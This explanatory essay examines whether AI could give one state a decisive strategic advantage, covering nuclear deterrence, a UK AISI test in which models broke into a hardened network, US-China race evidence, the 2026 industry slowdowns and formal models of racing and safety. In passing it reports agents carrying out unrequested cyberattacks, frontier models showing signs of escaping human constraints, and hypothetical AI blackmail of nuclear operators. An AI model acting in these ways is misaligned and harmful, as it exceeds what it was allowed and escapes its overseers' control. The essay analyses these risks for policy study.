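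A state could also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles. Fearon suggests that a state facing a near-perfect missile shield might hide small nuclear devices inside its rival's territory, much as smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. These countermeasures might restore deterrence, but at great risk. A bomb hidden near a foreign city is hard to guard, and its discovery during a crisis could start the war it was meant to deter.

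### Disabling the command network

A surviving weapon is useless if nobody can order its launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see blocking such orders as perhaps the most plausible way for AI to prevent retaliation. Leaders in a bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles, but they still depend on digital networks to reach their forces.

AI systems became much better at breaking into networks during 2026. In April a model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from a much harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports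 that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

The models started on a computer with access to the network but no login details. They had to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator who controlled the research department's systems. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risks for all organisations.

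These results do not show that a nuclear command system would fail. The test network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also needed to reach only one account. An attacker who wanted to prevent nuclear retaliation would have to block every channel from a country's leaders to every submarine, launcher and bomber at once. The attacker could not try 12 times, because a failed attempt might start a war.

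Parts of nuclear command systems are also air-gapped, meaning that no cable or radio link connects them to outside networks. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even AGI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap. Fearon expects states to respond to better AI by disconnecting these systems more thoroughly. Orders to submarines still have to travel by radio, but he thinks strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect them.

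But air gaps are not perfect. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems were not on the internet. Somebody probably carried it in on a USB drive. The Modern War Institute at West Point says that armed forces are integrating AI ever more closely with nuclear command and communications, which could create new ways in. The AISI test also gives some reason to be cautious about assuming a network is secure, since the people who built the test network knew of no way in when they finished it. Some of the test's limitations would also matter less in a real attack. AISI had to switch off the models' safeguards, but a state with its own model need not have any, and AISI expects that larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

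Results on other tests are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges in a set involving real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable command networks only temporarily. The victim's engineers would start repairing them, so Fearon thinks the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government before communications returned. The victim might also have prepared for a loss of communications. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and received no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch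 authority to local commanders. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

A system like Perimeter makes attacking the leadership less attractive but an accidental launch more likely. Horowitz expects that the less confidence states have in their second-strike capability, the more likely they are to integrate AI into their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A rival's progress in AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war long before it made a disarming strike possible.

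### Weapons that nobody has foreseen

The hardest objection to answer is that superintelligence might find methods people cannot foresee. A strategist in 1930 could have worked out a good defence against every existing bomber and still not have foreseen the atomic bomb. Winter-Levy grants that AI might invent entirely new ways of tracking submarines. If so, the failure of every method people can now think of is only weak evidence that deterrence would hold.

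Fearon answers that taking this argument to its conclusion leaves nothing to discuss. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, there would be infinitely many threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with such power. He also expects that even a superintelligence would struggle to predict wars years ahead or to make a complicated plan work perfectly the first time.

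But Fearon's argument that deterrence would survive depends on certain AI abilities being improbable, as he thinks they are. His whole response to the idea of AI that can detect every smuggled bomb is "That would really be something." He also admits that he does not know what anyone could do if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail the people who operate a nuclear command system, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's top five problems.

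An unforeseen weapon would still take time to build and deploy. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt their nuclear forces. If it does, an arsenal that used to be safe could become vulnerable for a time.

Such a period would be most dangerous if the victim did not know about it. Rivals can see a country covering the seabed with sensors or building a huge missile shield, and can start on countermeasures. But if the country uses better AI to analyse satellite images and signals it already collects, they see nothing change. Even then, Winter-Levy expects governments to need time to test the system, rewrite their plans and rehearse an attack that leaves no room for error.

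Fearon's argument therefore seems strong if one side leads by a few months and its rival keeps adapting. It is weaker if an intelligence explosion gives one side the equivalent of decades of military research before the other can respond. Nobody has shown whether such research would produce a way to disarm a nuclear power.

### Coercion without conquest

A state might not need to disarm its rival if it could get what it wanted through conventional military or economic pressure. Nuclear threats are most credible when a country's survival is at stake, and few people would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a tariff or an uninhabited island.

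Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might take or hold territory of marginal value. He cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks one side might gain a large short-term advantage if it could find all its enemy's cyber intrusions while disabling the enemy's military communications. China might use better targeting against American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AI will generally help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves to improved surveillance and fire.

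Weisiger also expects a smaller advantage from AI than enthusiasts do, at least against another advanced military. In Ukraine, both sides have countered each other's drones with jamming and simple nets. Any AI system that gave one side a large advantage would become the enemy's most important target, and the army using it would have to keep replacing its losses. Weisiger adds that an opponent who studied a military AI might find blind spots, as people do with current systems, which solve hard problems but also make basic mistakes.

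Because of these limits, the contest depends on factories, and therefore on economic growth. A country that used AI to produce most of the world's goods could replace drones faster than anyone else, cut rivals off from trade and offer those rivals' allies better terms. But according to Winter-Levy, the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over the issues that matter most to Russia. Fearon argues more generally that a nuclear state can respond to coercion over vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war.

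A nuclear-armed country could still lose interests that are not vital, such as a market, an ally or a disputed island, one at a time, because no single loss would be worth a nuclear war. After enough of these losses, it would no longer be a great power, though it would still be safe from invasion. States without nuclear weapons would be worse off, since they could rely only on a nuclear ally's promise to protect them. So nuclear weapons probably prevent outright conquest, but they do not rule out an economic lead that leaves other countries with little influence. Such a lead would not be a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense, but rivals might find it almost as frightening.

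### The American nuclear monopoly

For about four years, the United States had a monopoly on a weapon that looked decisive. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. Nobody could have retaliated against American cities with nuclear weapons in that time, yet the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin for almost a year and built its own bomb.

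One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and would have had to deliver them with propeller-driven bombers. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself bring about surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army might have overrun much of western Europe. By the definition used here, the United States probably did not have a decisive strategic advantage for most of those years, because it could not have dominated the Soviet Union even if it had chosen to.

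American leaders were also unwilling to try. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and that they did not want another war or want the world to see them as the aggressor. Permanently preventing a Soviet bomb would have required either such a war or Soviet consent to international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused.

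A larger arsenal does not solve the problem of governing a defeated country. Weisiger observes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and that the United States had enough military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose its preferred governments. Weisiger therefore doubts that even a country with a reliable nuclear monopoly could win everyday international disputes, let alone rule the world. AI propaganda might not help, since people could resist more fiercely if they suspected that a foreign machine had written the occupier's messages.

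Some of the limits on the American nuclear monopoly would also apply to the leader in AI. It would still need factories to turn designs into weapons and would still have to govern hostile populations. It would also start from a worse position than the United States did in 1945, because its main rivals already have nuclear weapons. It would have to disarm them to gain the monopoly the United States started with.

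Moral restraint might be weaker for a state with advanced AI than it was for the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons. Truman's government would have had to kill hundreds of thousands of people or more to exploit its nuclear monopoly. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's nuclear forces might kill nobody at first, so a leader could find it much easier to order and justify. Restraint also depends on who leads the race, since a dictator would have less reason to worry about what the public would tolerate.

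Scarcity might also limit advanced AI less than it limited early nuclear weapons. American engineers had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium for every new bomb, whereas an AI developer can copy a finished model to as many chips as it has. Running more copies would be like having more hackers, analysts and weapons designers, though it would not add missiles or submarines.

The clearest difference from the American atomic monopoly is that a lead in AI could keep growing. Atomic bombs did not help American scientists design better ones, so Soviet scientists, helped by spies at Los Alamos, could catch up by solving a fixed problem. The Soviet Union also did not need to match the American arsenal, because a country with even a few deliverable bombs is far harder to coerce than a country with none. In an intelligence explosion, AI would help design better AI, so a follower could reach the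 leader's old level and find that the gap had grown. Its best protection would then be the nuclear weapons it already had.

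## Whether companies and governments are racing for such a prize

Premise 2 is that rivals believe in a decisive prize, or take the possibility seriously enough to act on it. Hurrying does not prove that they do. Carmakers hurry to release electric cars without expecting the winner to put all the others out of business for good.

Stated aims, spending, haste, secrecy and a refusal to slow down are all evidence that competitors are racing for a winner-take-all prize, but some are stronger evidence than others. A politician risks nothing by promising to win a race, and a company will spend heavily and work fast for ordinary profits. Secrecy and other efforts to keep technology from rivals are stronger evidence, because a state that expected the first finisher to dominate everyone else would be unlikely to let its companies sell advanced chips to its main rival. The strongest evidence is what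 a competitor does when speed becomes dangerous. If it thought second place was worthless, it would accept a lot of danger before slowing down, unless it feared losing control of its AI even more than losing the race.

### The United States

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues report that it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, compares the AI race to the race to the moon, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and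 national security. The United States won the moon race, which had an obvious finish.

In September 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there should be some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces".

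None of these statements explains what the winner would get. The Biden administration probably came closer to the winner-take-all view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas were part of the reason for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

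Trump's advisers disagree about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, described a race for market share instead. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes him as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses American AI technology and loses if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. The loser of such a race can try again with the next generation of products.

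American policy on chips fits Sacks's idea better than Trump's slogan. Sacks cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The administration also let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They add that neither the United States nor China has imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

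There is also no state project on the scale the commission wanted, and the American government talks about a winner-take-all race much more than it acts as if it were in one. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. The federal figure leaves out military spending, but the gap is so wide that companies and their investors clearly determine the pace of development.

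### China

China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, its purpose is to spread AI through the country's industries, and its most urgent priorities are the economy and demographic problems. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this wording is cautious and does not commit China to getting there first. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which made countries richer over decades but did not give the first country to use them permanent control over the others.

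China's use of its computing power also suggests that its government is not racing for such a prize. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. A government trying to win a race with a fifth of its rival's capacity would presumably gather its chips in one place, but Transformer found no concerted effort to do so. Chinese developers also have much less money. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

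Rendall and colleagues concluded from evidence of this kind in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They add that they can only judge what China does in public.

A month later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that took the subject much more seriously. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

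The essay makes it harder to claim that China's leaders have never heard the argument for a decisive prize, or that they regard it as American science fiction. But it is ambiguous evidence of a race. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence has a reason not to rush to build it, but might also decide that it cannot let the United States alone have an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the race is a fiction

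Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance whom Rendall and colleagues quote, writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Transformer article, written by one of his co-authors, gives an early example. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

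Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction that China is racing dangerous because it could come true. American officials who believe it speed up their own programme and try to hold China back. Chinese officials then see a rival that openly seeks dominance, and those who want to go slowly lose the argument at home. If China responds with a crash programme, the Americans will take it as proof that China was racing all along.

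There is a little evidence that the second step has begun. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

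One objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is that fear of China may be justified even if chip companies and defence contractors profit from it. The Transformer article grants that some of the people spreading the story sincerely believe it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's published plans are weak evidence of what it intends, because a state that was racing would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

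China may also be cautious more because it lacks chips than because it is indifferent to the prize. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale doesn't make sense for Chinese laboratories because they have too few advanced chips and too little capital. If the chip shortage is the main reason for China's caution, the country could start to race as soon as it had enough chips.

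Another reply is that China could get ahead without racing for dominance. Kahl and Mitre say that it is catching up fast, through its own innovation and the theft of intellectual property. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) responds in *The Race to What?* that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it. Turning a better model into a fleet of drones still requires minerals, factories and trained soldiers, and one country can lead in mathematics benchmarks while another leads in robotics. Bauschard nevertheless agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

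Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about the Chinese government, at least up to late 2026. The chip shortage explains why the government behaves as it does, but doesn't show that he is wrong. He is less convincing if he means that the race would end once Americans stopped talking about China, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another.

### Five races instead of one

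Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND think that the argument over who is winning runs several contests together. They count five, and their view of each is quite different:

| Race | How Kahl and Mitre see it |
| --- | --- |
| To build AGI | The United States has a narrow and fragile lead, with China's best models only months behind |
| To use AI in the armed forces and intelligence | American procurement is slow, and China has an advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons |
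| To use AI throughout the economy | American companies excel in software, but China installs more industrial robots than anyone |
| To supply the world with AI technology | American companies concentrate on wealthy countries, while China offers subsidised systems to poorer ones |
| To the bottom on safety | Both countries are tempted to cut corners, and both should try to avoid this race |

Only the first of these looks much like a sprint to a single prize. In the second, third and fourth, a country does better or worse by degrees and can recover lost ground, and the fifth has no winner. Kahl and Mitre warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the larger contest. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, likewise think the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model.

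Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, takes the five races as a starting point and argues that the winner of the first would receive benefits that are small at first and grow over years, rather than a prize handed over at the finish. Accidents, misuse and social disruption would reduce those benefits. A country that came second but managed these problems better could end up ahead.

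Suppose the first country to get advanced AI gains 100 units of benefit a year and loses 40 to accidents and disruption. A second country starts two years later and gains the same benefit, but loses only 20 a year. Eight years after the first country started, both have a net gain of 480, and from then on the second country is ahead.

This result depends on both countries getting the same benefits each year once they have the technology. If the leader's AI kept improving faster than the follower's, as in an intelligence explosion, the leader's yearly benefits would grow too, and the follower might never catch up. Winning the first race might then decide the second, third and fourth, since a superintelligent system could presumably help to run factories and plan wars. The division into five races therefore describes the competition so far well, but it does not refute people who expect the first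 race to decide the others.

### Competition between companies

In a winner-take-all market, such as social networks, each new customer makes the product more useful to the others, so the leader becomes very hard to displace. The market for AI models has not worked like that so far. By September 2026, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, was beating OpenAI "at its own game" (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The leader in the model rankings kept changing that autumn.

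Revenue has shifted just as quickly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a Fortune article from November 2026, gives the company's quarterly revenue as $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth like this shows how much a company can gain by having the best products and how little protection the previous leader had. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term contracts for computing power. A company that had won its market could have raised its prices to cover those costs, although one growing this fast might prefer to keep its customers happy.

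Ordinary commercial motives can therefore explain the companies' haste. Karpf reports that Anthropic, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, which is about the yearly output of the American economy. Even a modest share of that market would justify enormous spending, whether or not the companies believed in a decisive strategic advantage.

Some AI company leaders do seem to believe in a larger prize. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a plan in which allied democracies would use a lead in AI to build a superior military, and would offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Anthropic also has its own reason to stay ahead. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a responsible company attracts the best staff and its competitors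 have to copy it. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices.

Companies also use the race with China to resist regulation. In the Senate in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, argued that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan in 2025 mention China more than 30 times, and the company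 cited the need to beat China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

Companies have used the idea of a race to argue both for and against a ban on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic argues that the United States must keep the chips from China to stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells them, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A company's talk of a race therefore reveals little about what it believes.

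### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 several companies asked for delays, and two of them held back their own models. Companies that believed second place was worthless would be expected to resist every delay.

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

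That point seemed to arrive within two months. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

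Amodei's three-step plan for a slowdown assumes a race with China. Companies would first give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, then companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Bauschard explains that, in the second step, Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead.

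Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct about winning was correct. Karpf accepted that a commercial race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but pointed out that the man asking for a slower race was winning it, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had already answered the worry about China in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

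OpenAI then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The decision set OpenAI back only briefly, since it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

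On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit the speed of AI research done by AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

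*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would appear to give away half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic has postponed one training run, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay changes very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this figure is only slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the models they already have.

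Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A waiting period affects research directly and would apply to every new model, so it should have more effect than delaying a single training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) goes further and proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make models more capable. It estimates the effect of a 15 percent cap from January 2027 on an example company that starts at 64 percent.

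| Measure | Event delayed | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on computing power | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

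Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because a waiting company can still do research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one family of forecasting models with very uncertain inputs, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

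If the estimate of two to three days is roughly right, Amodei's account of what Anthropic gave up also needs some correction. Anthropic may lose weeks of sales by releasing its next product late, which matters a good deal in the commercial race. But its research hardly slows down, so it gives up almost none of its position in a race to superintelligence. The six-week delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice some revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would sacrifice a decisive lead. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra has the same weakness as evidence, since a company can keep a model from the public and still learn from it.

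The companies' requests for regulation may be more revealing than their own delays. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Such a request makes sense for a company that is afraid of going too fast but equally afraid of slowing down alone. A company that put winning above everything else would ask for a law that bound it only if it expected the law to hurt its competitors more.

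Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project disagrees, and in July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal and notes that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China, so it wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. But if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

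## How a winner-take-all prize pushes rivals to cut safety

Premise 3 is that belief in a decisive prize makes rivals race and cut safety. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have built formal models of how this happens. The models leave out most of what real companies and governments care about, but researchers can use them to work out when the prize outweighs the fear of disaster.

### Trading safety for speed

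*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

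A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1, the winner-take-all case, regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's is 0.3 above the runner-up's. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. If the runner-up stays behind, its payoff is 0.6 × (1 − enmity). At an enmity of 0.5, that is also 0.3, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. At an enmity of 1, the payoff for staying behind is zero, so the runner-up overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could tie only by taking no precautions.

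The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 40 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and 70 percent at an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses full safety only if its lead is at least 1, which is too large for any rival to close even by dropping every precaution.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows this chance, calculated from the paper's formulas, at an enmity of 1 with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

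| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Two teams are safest when neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by 0.1 then raises a team's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. Because the team would win half the time anyway, the same cut also lowers its chance of a successful AI by 5 points, which offsets the gain, so it has no reason to give up full safety. But a team that knows it has a narrow lead has a very good reason to cut safety. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

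By this reasoning, the autumn of 2026 was a bad time for safety, since the leading models were close together and anyone could look up their scores. Halving enmity to 0.5 would reduce the risk for two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 percent. Having fewer teams usually reduces the risk too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer have enough computing power to finish first, however.

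The model's main weakness is its assumption that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. It therefore cannot represent a government that would much rather be dominated than see everyone die.

### Two countries that can accelerate or hold back

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat disaster as a separate loss, which can be of any size. In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate. The first to get AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a probability x of being first, where x is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the expected loss from the extra danger.

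With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, two cautious countries can each expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, or 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − c, or 76 − c. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | c = 10 | c = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Cautious | 66 | 56 |
| Cautious | Accelerate | 34 | 24 |
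| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 40 |

At c = 10, a country does better by accelerating, since it gets 66 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious and 50 instead of 34 if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be cautious doesn't help because each side gains by breaking it.

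At c = 20, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious too, scoring 60 instead of 56. Mutual caution is now stable, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still scores 40 by accelerating and only 24 by being cautious.

Accelerating adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize, or 16 in this example. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are trapped in a race.

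At c = 18 the countries are not trapped. If second place becomes worthless, so that B falls from 20 to 0, accelerating adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the expected prize. That is more than 18, so they are trapped again. They race only because losing has become worse, since the danger of the technology and the value of first place have not changed. If the runner-up could instead catch up quickly, so that second place was worth 60, accelerating would add only 8, and even a c of 10 would be enough to make mutual caution stable.

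Stability alone doesn't guarantee caution, since each country also has to trust the other. In the example with B = 20, caution is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will be cautious is above 16 ÷ c. That threshold is 80 percent at c = 20 and 40 percent at c = 40. So the worse the disaster would be, the less a country has to trust its rival for caution to be the better choice.

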